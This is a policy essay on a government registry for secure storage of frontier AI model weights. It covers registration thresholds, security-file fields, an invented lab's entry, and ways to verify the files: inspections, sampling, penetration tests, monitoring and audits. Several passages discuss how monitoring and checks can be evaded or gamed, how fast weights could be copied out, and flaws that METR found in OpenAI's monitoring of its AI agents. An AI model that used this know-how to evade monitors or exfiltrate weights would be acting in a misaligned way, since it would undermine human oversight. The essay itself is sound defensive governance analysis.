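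When a lab rents space from a cloud provider, the provider may run the doors, hire the guards and keep the visitor logs, while the lab knows only what its contract promises. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report whether a model runs on their own premises or in the cloud, and to name the provider. An official would then know whom to call, but not which of a large provider's buildings to ask about. It would be better for the provider to file the site record and for the lab to link to it, so that the lab isn't vouching for security measures it may have no right to test. A provider with four labs in one building would also file once, instead of each lab describing the building separately.

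A law that covers only developers misses companies that hold a model they didn't train, for example to sell access to it through their own cloud service. The chemical programme avoided this gap by covering anyone who possessed, or planned to possess, enough of a listed chemical. A similar rule for model weights would need an exception for published ones, or everyone who had downloaded them would have to register.

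### Computing power, revenue and capability

McKernon and colleagues suggest that a model should enter the registry if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It learned from at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters (weights) at a time when it runs.
- Its training took at least 10²³ operations, and it either learned mainly from data in a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes such work easier.

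They chose the numbers in 2024 to leave out every model deployed before that January and to catch the next generation.

Computing power is a convenient basis for a threshold because a lab can estimate it before training starts, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) points out that a smaller model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one. It is also unclear whether the total should include side processes, such as preparing the training data, so a lab that wanted to stay under the threshold would have some freedom in how it counted.

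Better techniques also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a lab can match a 10²⁶-operation model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations two years later, and with about 1.6 × 10²⁴ four years later. The legislature should lower the threshold to keep up if it fears biological weapons. If it mainly fears that a rival state will gain a lead by stealing a model, it could even raise the threshold as everyone catches up.

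A revenue threshold, such as New York's, spares small firms, but a company's revenue doesn't show what a thief could do with its model. A new lab with $3 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale would fall below the threshold, even if it had an excellent model and a security team of four. A government laboratory might have no revenue. Revenue is better suited to setting fees or giving small firms more time than to deciding who is exempt.

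A capability threshold most closely matches the reason for protecting a model, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and by the time someone can, there are weights to steal. Tests can also miss capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, treats one round of testing as showing the least a model can do, and says OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. A registrar could adopt the same rule, especially since the lab usually runs the tests and would have less work to do if it found nothing.

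Relying on a single criterion for registration would be unwise. A registry can use planned computing power to bring in large models before training, and capability tests to add smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

### Internal models and published weights

McKernon and colleagues would have a lab register a model before giving the public access to it, so models that are never released would not be registered. This would exempt some models that matter for security, since a lab may keep its best model, the one a thief would most want, for its own research. OpenAI's framework applies its risk assessments to internally used models only "in some cases," although it does list protections for unreleased weights. A security registry should cover any model whose weights are secret, whether or not anyone outside the lab can use it.

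Nobody needs to steal published weights, because they are free to download. McKernon and colleagues still want the registry to record a model's licence and whether users can get its weights, training data and source code. They point out that a developer can't withdraw a published model after finding a dangerous flaw, and that users can remove its safeguards with a little extra training.

The security file for a model with openly published weights can be short, but the lab should still file one because it may have kept the code and data secret, and because an attacker could replace the official download with an altered version. The lab could include a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file, so that users can check their copies. The weights need the same protection as any others until the lab publishes them. A company that privately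 trains a published model further, for example on virus research, also has a new secret to protect.

### Registering before training

McKernon and colleagues give practical reasons for requiring registration before deployment rather than early in development. Early on, a lab doesn't know what its model can do or how much computing power later training will take, so early filings would be less accurate, and many would cover models that labs later abandon. Deployment is also when many people outside the lab first get the chance to misuse a model, which makes it a natural deadline for a registry focused on misuse.

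They accept that weights can leak before then, and that other industries register earlier. US drug companies register a new drug before clinical trials, pesticide makers register before manufacturing begins, and nuclear plants undergo review from the design stage. In the long run, they want governments to have some information about models during development too.

Thieves can steal a model long before it is deployed, because labs save snapshots of the weights throughout training so that they can resume after a fault. Suppose training takes 13 weeks and testing takes another 13. A snapshot from the end of week 11 has had about 85% of the training. If the lab registers the model the day before release, thieves will have had months to steal a version nearly as good as the final one before the registrar learns that the model exists.

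An earlier trigger would require the lab to file a notice before any training run it expects to exceed the threshold. The notice would give the planned computing power, the sites, a provisional security level and the name of the person responsible. If the sites already have records, the notice would be only a page or two, because the lab could refer to the descriptions of their locks and networks. The lab would complete the model record when training ends and revise it before release, once it has test results. It would also have to file a notice if a smaller run grew past the threshold, and it would need a simple way to withdraw the notice for a run it had abandoned.

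The paperwork would take little time. If eight labs each start six large training runs and release two models a year, registration before release would produce 16 filings a year and registration before training would produce 48 notices. At two working days each, the notices would take 96 working days across the industry. Small experiments would stay below the threshold, which addresses much of the concern about burdening researchers.

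The risk to secrecy is a more serious drawback, because a list of planned training runs would interest competitors, investors and spies. The notice would delay a lab only if the lab had to wait for an inspection before starting a run, which would turn the notice into a licence.

### Model families and the twice-yearly confirmation

Labs constantly modify their models. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI first described it, and by 2024 it had at least fifty. To avoid requiring a full filing for each model, McKernon and colleagues propose letting a lab register a family and describe its most capable members in full. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the previous most capable one, for example by 20%, in size, computing power, training data or a dangerous ability. For smaller changes, the lab would report only the new version's name.

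The 20% rule has a loophole if it compares each version with the one before. A lab could release four versions, each 19% larger than the last, and the final one would be about twice the size of the original (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without needing a full filing. The registrar can close the loophole by measuring growth from the last full filing. McKernon and colleagues also propose a time limit, after which a new version has to start a new family, because better techniques can make a model much more capable without making it larger.

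Holding every member of a model family to the same security requirements would discourage labs from putting all their models in one family. A security registry should also require the members' weights to be stored in the same places and accessible to the same people. If a lab sends one version to a customer's data centre, that version needs its own record, even if it is only 1% larger than the others.

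Twice a year, the lab would confirm that its entry is still accurate or correct it. McKernon and colleagues think quarterly updates would put constant pressure on labs while adding little, and that yearly ones would leave the registry out of date. OpenAI already has a similar schedule, since its framework commits it to deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. However, it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Security can get worse even if the model stays the same, for example if the lab moves the weights to a building with fewer guards.

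A lab confirming its registry entry should have to repeat its search for copies and file the new totals. If it reported 44 copies in January and 61 in July, an official could ask about the additional 17. Ticking a "no change" box is nearly worthless as confirmation, because someone can do it without looking.

### What chemical plants had to file

The US chemical security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), required many sites to complete a screening form but only high-risk sites to have a security plan. A site had to complete the online form if it had more than a set amount of any of over 300 chemicals, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that ran the programme. CISA reviewed tens of thousands of forms to decide which sites were high-risk. By July 2023, about 3,200 sites were in the programme, according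 to the American Coatings Association's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Update*.

After screening, a high-risk site assessed its own vulnerabilities and wrote a site plan for the agency to approve. The agency also placed the site in one of four risk tiers, but accounts differ on when. According to the coatings association, the agency chose the tier after reading the vulnerability assessment. CISA's *CFATS Resubmitting a Top-Screen Fact Sheet* ties the tier to the screening form, since a change in a site's chemicals could change its tier. In SAFE-AI, Mitch and colleagues assign the tier after the lab's registration and self-assessment but before its security plan. Whatever the order, an AI registrar should base the tier on planned computing power rather than the lab's account of its own weaknesses, because the lab would have a reason to understate those weaknesses and would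 find its computing power hard to understate.

Each chemical site's security plan had to meet 18 performance standards covering subjects such as fences, staff vetting, incident response and training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CISA offered guidance but let the sites choose their own measures. That works only while the guidance is current, but the programme's cybersecurity guidance went more than a decade without an update. A template for AI security files would go out of date much faster, so the law should require the registrar to revise it every year.

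Congress let the legal authority for CFATS expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill. Senator Rand Paul argued that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated the work of other agencies. The claim of duplication had some merit, as a federal review in 2021 had compared CFATS with eight other programmes and found some duplicate requirements in six of them. An AI registrar could avoid some duplication by accepting documents that labs already write, such as the security reports that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office.

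After the expiry, sites no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their plans, and CISA's *Industry Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Resources* confirms that the agency could no longer inspect them. Sites could keep their fences and cameras, but they could no longer check new staff against the federal terrorist watchlist, because only the government could run that check. CISA had extended the checks to the two lowest tiers four years earlier. If an AI registry lapsed in the same way, labs would still have their inventories and access lists but would lose any vetting that depended on the government.

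### What pathogen laboratories have to file

The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, tracks people more closely. According to McKernon and colleagues, an organisation must name a responsible contact, list the agents it will handle and who has access to them, and explain its safety and security measures. Officials inspect organisations to confirm this information and run background checks on key individuals.

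Such a list is harder to make for model weights. People reach a pathogen by opening a freezer, but they reach weights through accounts. One engineer may have several accounts, and an AI agent may have one too. An administrator without access may be able to grant it to himself. The list should therefore include everyone who has access, everyone who can grant it, and the cloud provider's staff who can touch the servers.

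If eight labs each list 300 people and each check takes an official ten hours, checking everyone would take 24,000 hours, or 15 full-time staff for a year. If the government checks only people who can copy the whole weights file, and each lab keeps to the 20 that RAND suggests for SL3, one official could do the checks in a year. The labs could vet everyone else themselves and record the dates in their registry file.

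### The security file, field by field

Reuel and colleagues object that it isn't clear what information a model registry should store or how anyone could verify it. They are discussing how to track systems that change often and combine several models with input and output filters. It is hard even to tell when an update to such a system has produced a new model.

The objection is weaker for security than for behaviour. A small update can change how a model answers questions without changing where it is stored or who can access it. A registrar can also test each proposed field by asking what an official would do differently after reading it, and what evidence could show that a lab's answer was false. These eight fields pass that test, but the number of employees at a lab, which McKernon and colleagues list as optional, probably fails it.

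| Field | What the lab states | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Every copy of the weights, including snapshots and backups, and the related code, data and encryption keys | Results of an automated search of the lab's storage, with a list of systems it did not cover |
| Locations | Every site that holds a copy, and who controls the building | Lease or cloud contract, floor plan, and the provider's own site record |
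| People with access | Every person and software account that can reach the weights, and which of them can copy the file | A list exported from the access system, matched against staff records and vetting dates |
| Measures | Each protection, the assets it covers and the attacker it should stop | System settings, copy logs, door logs and equipment records |
| Known weaknesses | Faults the lab has found but not fixed, with a deadline for each | The security team's internal list of faults, and records of decisions to accept a risk |
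| Test results | Who tested what, when, how far they got and what was off limits | The testers' full report and the results of any retest |
| Emergency plan | Who does what after a theft or break-in, and how quickly | A timed record of the latest drill |
| Accountable officer | The senior person who signs the file and can order changes | A board decision that gives this person the authority and budget |

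The inventory is the hardest field to get right. McKernon and colleagues would accept a 10% error in a model's reported size or computing power, which does no harm. But an inventory that is 98% complete may still omit a forgotten backup server, and a thief needs only one copy. No search can prove that there are no other copies, so the lab should also list the systems it did not search, so that an official can see where a forgotten copy might be.

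Labs will be most reluctant to fill in the field for known weaknesses, because a written list of unfixed faults is valuable to an attacker and could hurt the lab in a lawsuit. But every large computer network has unfixed faults, so an empty field would be a bad sign. A lab is more likely to be candid if the law doesn't punish it for a fault that it reported and is fixing on time.

### Claims that an inspector can check

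A lab can fill in every field of a file and still disclose very little. OpenAI's framework states that "access is tightly managed", which is hard to disprove. Its list of specific measures, such as encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs, is better, but it doesn't specify which actions need approval or how many people must give it. It also says that granting access to model parameters "may be monitored and logged", which would be true even if nobody had ever logged anything. Labs have good reason to be vague about their defences in a public document, but much less in a confidential file.

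In November 2026 OpenAI made a much more useful kind of claim, one that an inspector can test. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on the 18th, sets out how the company contains and monitors its models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that tracks the jobs in which models run on the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. An inspector can choose a running job, ask for a halt and time it. OpenAI also designed model output to stop if the system itself fails, which an inspector could test by switching the system off.

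The claimed 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they leave out the time it takes to notice a problem. The system covers research jobs, and the claim may not extend to the models that serve customers. Halting a model's output also might not stop a file transfer that the model had already started. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief can copy about 44 gigabytes in 35 seconds, less than 5% of a 1-terabyte file, but can copy the whole file if nobody notices for a quarter of an hour. A security file should therefore give the time from the first sign of trouble to the halt, as measured in drills.

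Labs can rewrite most vague claims this way. "We restrict copying of the weights" could become "two people approve every copy, and the log for January to June lists 26 copies and 52 approvals". An inspector can count the approvals and look for copies missing from the log.

### An entry for an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Osier has a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte. It owns one data centre, Site A, and rents space in another, Site B, where the model answers customers' questions. A total of 400 accounts can reach the weights. A shortened version of its security file might look like this:

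| Field | Osier's entry |
|---|---|
| Asset inventory | 44 copies: a master copy, a backup and 12 training snapshots at Site A, and 30 working copies at Site B. The last search did not cover old laptops. |
| Locations | Osier controls Site A. A cloud provider controls Site B and has filed its own site record. |
| People with access | 315 accounts belong to 300 employees and contractors, and 85 to software, including 35 AI agents. 18 people can copy the whole file. |
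| Measures | Two people approve each copy of the master or backup. Hardware limits outgoing data from Site A to 137 megabytes a day. Site B has alerts for unusual transfers but no hardware limit. |
| Known weaknesses | The two-person rule does not yet cover the snapshots (deadline: 1 March). Nine software accounts have no current owner (deadline: 15 January). |
| Test results | Outside testers spent four weeks on Site A in September and reached a snapshot from an engineer's laptop. A retest in November found that route closed. The provider did not allow tests at Site B. |
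| Emergency plan | Staff cut all outside connections within 10 minutes of an alert. The last drill took 14 minutes. |
| Accountable officer | The head of security, who reports to the board and can block any copy. |

Osier looks fairly careful, and no single entry is alarming. But 30 of the 44 copies (68%) are in a building that Osier doesn't control and that its testers have never tried to break into. That building also lacks the limit on outgoing data. The two-person rule covers only the master and the backup, so a dishonest engineer would find it easier to take a snapshot. A 10-gigabit connection can carry the whole file in a little over 13 minutes, which is less than the 14 minutes the last drill took.

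An official could find all of this in an afternoon by comparing the fields with each other, and would probably send the first inspector to Site B.

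## Checking the file against the lab

An official reading Osier's security file can see that Site B is the weak point, but only because Osier was honest. If Osier had written that hardware limits outgoing data at both sites, the official would have had no reason to start with Site B. To find out whether a file is true, someone has to compare it with the lab. From weakest to strongest, the methods are reading documents, interviewing staff, visiting sites, sampling records, penetration tests, exercises that imitate a capable attacker, and continuous monitoring. The stronger methods mostly cost more, so a registrar would use the cheaper ones to decide where to use the others.

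### Reading the documents

Documents can show that a lab has a rule, when the lab adopted it, and whether two records disagree. Suppose Osier's file lists 18 people who can copy the whole model, but the list exported from its access system has 21. The inspector has found an error without visiting the lab. Checking documents takes little extra work for the lab, perhaps a few days of answering questions, because it had to gather the evidence for the file anyway.

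Documents are also the easiest evidence to prepare for an inspector. A lab can write a tidy policy that none of its engineers has read. Records that staff keep for their own use, such as complaints that the approval system is too slow, are harder to stage, so an inspector should ask for some of these too. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a company's public documents with its private ones, and drawing an unfavourable conclusion if it refuses access without a good reason.

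The US Defense Department has long relied on companies' own paperwork. Its purchasing rules, known as DFARS, require contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. Since late 2020, many of them have had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and report the result. The contractor MORSECORP reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142, according to the US Department of Justice. MORSECORP corrected its entry eleven months later, after the government had subpoenaed it, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

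One company's case isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but the 2019 audit of contractors had already found similar gaps between what they claimed and what they did. The department's answer is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which has three levels. Contractors at the lowest level still assess themselves. At the middle level, many need a certificate from an accredited outside firm every three years, and at the top level government staff assess them. The department began writing CMMC into contracts only in November 2025 and planned to require outside certificates more widely a year later, so it is too early to know whether the certificates make contractors more secure. Three years is also a long time between checks for a lab that might replace most of its computers before the next one.

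### Interviewing staff

Interviews can reveal working practices that don't show up in the log. An inspector might ask a night-shift engineer what happens when a job fails at 3 a.m. and the second approver is asleep. If colleagues keep a spare security key in a drawer for such occasions, one person can make a copy alone, even though the log has two names beside every copy.

Twenty 90-minute interviews would take 30 hours of Osier's staff time, which is not much time for what an inspector might learn. But a lab can choose loyal employees, coach them, or put a lawyer in the room. The inspector should pick names from the access list, speak to each person alone and ask several people the same question. Even then, the inspector will learn little if employees think they could lose their jobs for answering honestly.

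OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 gave employees some reason to worry about this. Chan (2026) reported both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

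The three researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI attributed the dismissal to how Korbak communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

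Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't publish, since an employee who gives an outsider details of a lab's defences can do real damage. Either way, an employee who has read that a colleague lost a job over contact with an outside examiner may well say less to the next examiner.

A registry law could let any employee or contractor tell an inspector anything about the lab's security without asking permission, and forbid the lab to punish them for it. Inspectors would have to keep the information secret. The protection should also cover what employees tell specialists hired by the registrar, because a rule limited to civil servants would not have covered conversations with METR. It need not cover giving the same details to a journalist. California's protection for whistleblowers is narrower, and might not cover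 the person who knows about the key in the drawer.

Brundage and colleagues would go further at their highest level of audit and pay whistleblowers who reveal a theft or computing power that the lab hasn't accounted for. Payment might persuade people whom legal protection doesn't, although it could also attract false reports that inspectors would have to investigate.

### Visiting the sites

On a visit, an inspector can check that the doors lock, the cameras work and the guards do their rounds. The inspector can also compare the equipment on site with the equipment listed in the file. If Osier's record for Site A lists 40 racks of servers and the inspector counts 43, someone has to explain the extra three.

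If two Osier employees accompany the inspectors for 15 working days, each visit to Site A would take 30 days of staff time. Cloud providers have to cooperate too, so the law should give inspectors the right to enter any building that holds a registered model, whoever owns it. Otherwise inspectors would be kept out of Site B, as Osier's testers were.

Labs usually game a visit by preparing for it. Given a week's notice, a lab can repair a broken camera, which is good, but it can also remove an undeclared server. Brundage and colleagues include unannounced inspections only in their highest level of audit, a level they thought infeasible in January 2026. That seems too cautious for unannounced inspections. Walking round a data centre without warning requires a legal right to do so and an inspector who can recognise the equipment, but no new technology.

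The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids much of the problem by keeping at least two inspectors permanently at each nuclear power plant. They can look at any part of the plant on any day, so they see what it is like when nobody expects a visit. The Commission moves them after several years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. Copying this for 8 labs with 3 sites each would take 48 inspectors, compared with 18 for two visits a year. That would be hard to justify for every site, but perhaps not for the few buildings that hold the most dangerous models.

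### Sampling records

Labs produce far more records than an inspector can read. Suppose the door log at Osier's Site A has 20,000 entries for the past six months. The inspector picks 59 at random and compares each with the staff list and the camera footage. If 5% of the entries are faulty, each pick has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

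The same 59 picks are much less useful when faults are rare. Osier has 400 accounts that can reach its weights. If exactly one has the wrong permissions, the chance of picking it is 59 ÷ 400, or about 15%.

| What is wrong | Chance that 59 samples find at least one fault |
|---|---|
| 5% of entries in a long door log | 95% |
| 1% of entries in a long door log | 45% |
| 20 of the 400 accounts | 96% |
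| 9 of the 400 accounts | 77% |
| 1 of the 400 accounts | 15% |

Nine software accounts at Osier have no current owner. An inspector who relied on the sample alone would have missed all nine almost a quarter of the time, and would usually have found only one or two.

A clean sample can also miss many faults. If all 59 door entries are sound, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the log is faulty, but that could still be nearly 1,000 entries. This may be tolerable for a door log, because people forget their badges and hold doors for each other, and the inspector wants to know whether it happens constantly. But a thief needs only one account, so the inspector can't accept the same uncertainty when checking accounts.

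If only one of the 400 accounts were bad, the inspector would have to check 380 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is nearly as much work as checking them all. At 20 minutes each, checking 59 accounts would take about 20 hours, and checking all 400 would take about 133 hours. A program can compare every account with the list of approved permissions in minutes.

Any control that one fault can defeat needs a complete automated check. At Osier, these checks must cover the permissions of all 400 accounts, the location of every copy of the weights, every approval to copy them, every connection out of the two sites, and the accounts that can use the encryption keys. Sampling is good enough for controls that only have to work most of the time, such as staff training and visitor records. For background checks, an inspector could sample the 300 people with some access but should look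 at the record of each of the 18 who can copy the whole file.

The lab can game sampling by choosing the sample, or by giving the inspector a cleaned-up export to sample from. A cleaned-up export can also defeat a complete check. The inspector should take the records directly from the system that produces them, and compare sources that different teams control. For example, payroll records can reveal accounts that belong to people who have left, and the network equipment's count of outgoing data can reveal copies missing from the log.

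### What happened when researchers tested the card scanners

Automated checks can also fail because the program is bad at finding faults or because the company running it has little interest in reporting them. The best evidence comes from the payment card industry. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a working online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before getting a certificate.

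The researchers then hired six commercial scanning services, four of which the industry's standards body had approved. After each service's first scan, they fixed only as much as the service required and ordered more scans until the shop passed. All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. Two of them shared a scanning system and so had the same results.

| Service | Price | Approved | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
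|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Some failures were technical. For example, none of the services noticed that the shop sent sensitive information without encryption. Others look more like a lack of will. All six services saw that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which the scanning guidelines treat as a reason to refuse a certificate, but only two insisted on a fix. Shops pay for their own scans, so a service that fails too many shops may lose customers. The best scanner also reported a flaw that didn't exist, and the researchers had to change the shop's code to pass its scan.

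Rahaman and colleagues then used their own, less intrusive scanner on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They found that 1,031 of the sites, or 86%, had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They couldn't confirm which sites held certificates, but assumed that most did because banks require them. The data are from 2019. The study is strong evidence about cheap remote scans but not about thorough audits, because it didn't test the visits by human assessors that the industry requires of its largest merchants.

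Of the three regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI, only the one that Congress would create by law includes government penetration tests. The two voluntary regimes rely on regular vulnerability scans and an occasional outside audit, so they would depend much more on the quality of scanners.

A registrar could also use the researchers' method to test its own inspectors. With the lab's agreement, it could plant 20 harmless errors, such as dummy accounts with the wrong permissions. If the inspectors find 14, their detection rate is about 70%. If they also find 7 real errors of the same kind, there are probably about 10 in total, with about 3 still undetected. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic.

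### Penetration tests

Penetration testers try to get past a measure instead of asking whether it exists. When they succeed, the result is hard to dispute. Osier could hardly deny that there was a route from an engineer's laptop once its testers had used it. A failed attempt may be due to good defences, a weak team, a short deadline or bad luck.

The cost depends on the size of the team. Four testers working for four weeks, or 80 working days in total, would cost $240,000 at an assumed $3,000 a day each. The lab also has to lend staff to answer questions and make sure the test doesn't interrupt its service.

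The easiest way to game the test is to limit its scope. Osier's report on Site A is honest, but the testers never tested Site B. A lab can also hire a lenient firm, warn its security team of the dates, or close only the route the testers used and leave similar ones open. The registrar should therefore set the scope, approve the testers and receive their full report, and should sometimes send a different team for the retest.

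The lab could place a dummy file of the same size beside the weights, behind the same protections, and have the testers try to take it. If they succeed, a thief could have taken the weights. The testers shouldn't try to take the real weights, because a successful test would create another copy to protect.

### Exercises that imitate a capable attacker

A penetration test usually covers particular systems for a few weeks. In a larger exercise, a team acts as a specific kind of attacker and may target the building, the staff and the network together, while the defenders respond as they would to a real attack. This tests things that inspecting a single control can't, such as whether a guard who sees something odd knows whom to call.

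US nuclear power plants have the best-known programme of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock attack at each plant, normally at least once every three years. A trained team tries to reach equipment the plant needs to prevent a serious accident, and the plant's guards try to stop them, with laser equipment instead of live ammunition. The Commission sets the number, weapons and skills of the simulated attackers, and keeps the details secret. In an earlier version of the programme in the 1990s, the attackers exposed significant weaknesses in nearly half the exercises, even though the plants had months of notice and had passed ordinary inspections.

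The same industry shows how people can spoil such a test. In 2004 the plants' trade association chose a security company, Wackenhut, to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also employed the guards at about half of the plants, so it would often be testing its own guards. A year earlier, guards at Y-12, a government nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had done better in a mock attack than a computer simulation predicted. The Energy Department's inspector general found that some of them had seen the simulated attack plans beforehand, and concluded that the results were unreliable. Plants still know the date of an exercise in advance, partly because a second group of guards has to protect the plant while it takes place.

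For a lab, the registrar could base the attacker on RAND's categories. A realistic version of category 3 might be ten professionals working for three months, with help from an insider. That is about 600 working days, or $1.8 million at the same daily rate. This is more than RAND's budget for the attackers because it includes consultants' fees. A lab could probably afford a test like this every year or two.

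Nobody can fully imitate category 5, with its 1,000 people and $1 billion budget. But the registrar could start the exercise partway through, by giving the testers the access a powerful state might already have obtained. If a lab claims four independent layers of defence, the registrar can test each one as if the other three had failed. This is more useful than a three-month test in which a small team never gets past the first layer.

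### Continuous monitoring

Each of these checks describes the lab at a particular time. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often if they change more quickly. Auditors would review management and security culture once or twice a year, review them again after a major event such as a new model or a break-in, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any moment. At Osier, a monitor could raise an alert if a 45th copy of the weights appears or a 19th person gains the ability to copy the whole file.

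Unlike a visit, monitoring can show that a control stayed in place between visits. It is also the most intrusive method, because the lab has to run permanent equipment and tell an outsider what is happening inside its network. It would be safer to keep the raw logs at the lab and send the registrar only a daily summary and any alerts.

An attacker can evade monitoring by working where it doesn't reach, changing the records before the monitor reads them, or exploiting a weakness in it. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (October 2026) reported that METR had found several new weaknesses while testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes. Before the test, OpenAI could have described its monitoring accurately and still omitted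 these weaknesses, because it didn't know about them.

### Chips that report what they run

If a lab controls its own monitoring, the registrar has to trust the lab's software. Hardware attestation is a way to reduce this dependence. A chip reports which software a computer has loaded and signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it. In a typical design it works as follows:

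1. As the computer starts, the chip calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each piece of software.
2. An inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the lab can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
4. The inspector uses the manufacturer's public records to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

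For Osier, this check could confirm that the servers at Site A are running the approved version of the program that limits access to the weights. An inspector could repeat the check every hour without visiting, and the lab wouldn't have to reveal the weights.

But the approved software may itself have a flaw, and the chip would still report it as approved. A report made at startup may not reveal that someone later took control of the software. Every legitimate update produces a new hash, so someone has to examine the new version before adding it to the list. The method also covers only the computers that an inspector knows about, and an old backup server may have no suitable chip. The inspector also has to trust that the manufacturer kept its keys safe and that nobody has tampered with the chip. A dishonest lab would have plenty of opportunity to tamper, because the chips are in its own building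 for years.

Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for their highest level of audit, and would have auditors take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering. They report that OpenMined, which develops software for examining private data, has tried a related technique with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute could evaluate a model inside a protected area of a chip without seeing the model itself or revealing its tests to Anthropic. So far the technique has been tried only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A registrar could reasonably ask for attestation on servers that support it, but would be unwise to cancel any site visits as a result.

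### Outside audits of frontier labs

The same paper combines many of these methods in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an audit can make its readers. The scale is separate from RAND's security levels, so an auditor could be very confident that a lab is badly protected.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
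| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements and tests of one system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Internal documents, interviews and direct tests | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access and extensive monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampered monitoring or hardware |
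| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware attestation | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already perform AAL-1 audits and could be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year, but that AAL-3 was at least very difficult. They describe the cost figures as loose estimates.

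AAL-1 would be too weak for a security registry. Auditors at that level largely take the company's word for how it is organised, and spend most of their effort on what the model can do. AAL-2 would be a sensible minimum, because auditors would look for failures in basic controls and for differences between policy and practice. But they would still assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them.

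They also warn against judging a lab by the part that is easiest to examine. A lab may protect its public service well while leaving its weights or research code exposed, and an auditor who tested only the service would give a misleadingly good report. Labs also keep many versions of their models, including internal ones and copies in customers' data centres. Even an accurate audit of the best-known version may miss the copy a thief would choose.

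Outside scrutiny of labs has increased quickly since that proposal, though labs were not required to accept any of it. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and tested OpenAI's monitoring in October. Both were studies of specific problems, not full audits of how OpenAI protects its weights. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, to work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

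The broadest commitment comes from a September agreement with the White House, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as a continuation of self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its promise to hire an auditor just by signing a contract by the deadline. A registrar should ask each company whether its auditor will examine security at all, since the commitments' stated purpose is model safety.

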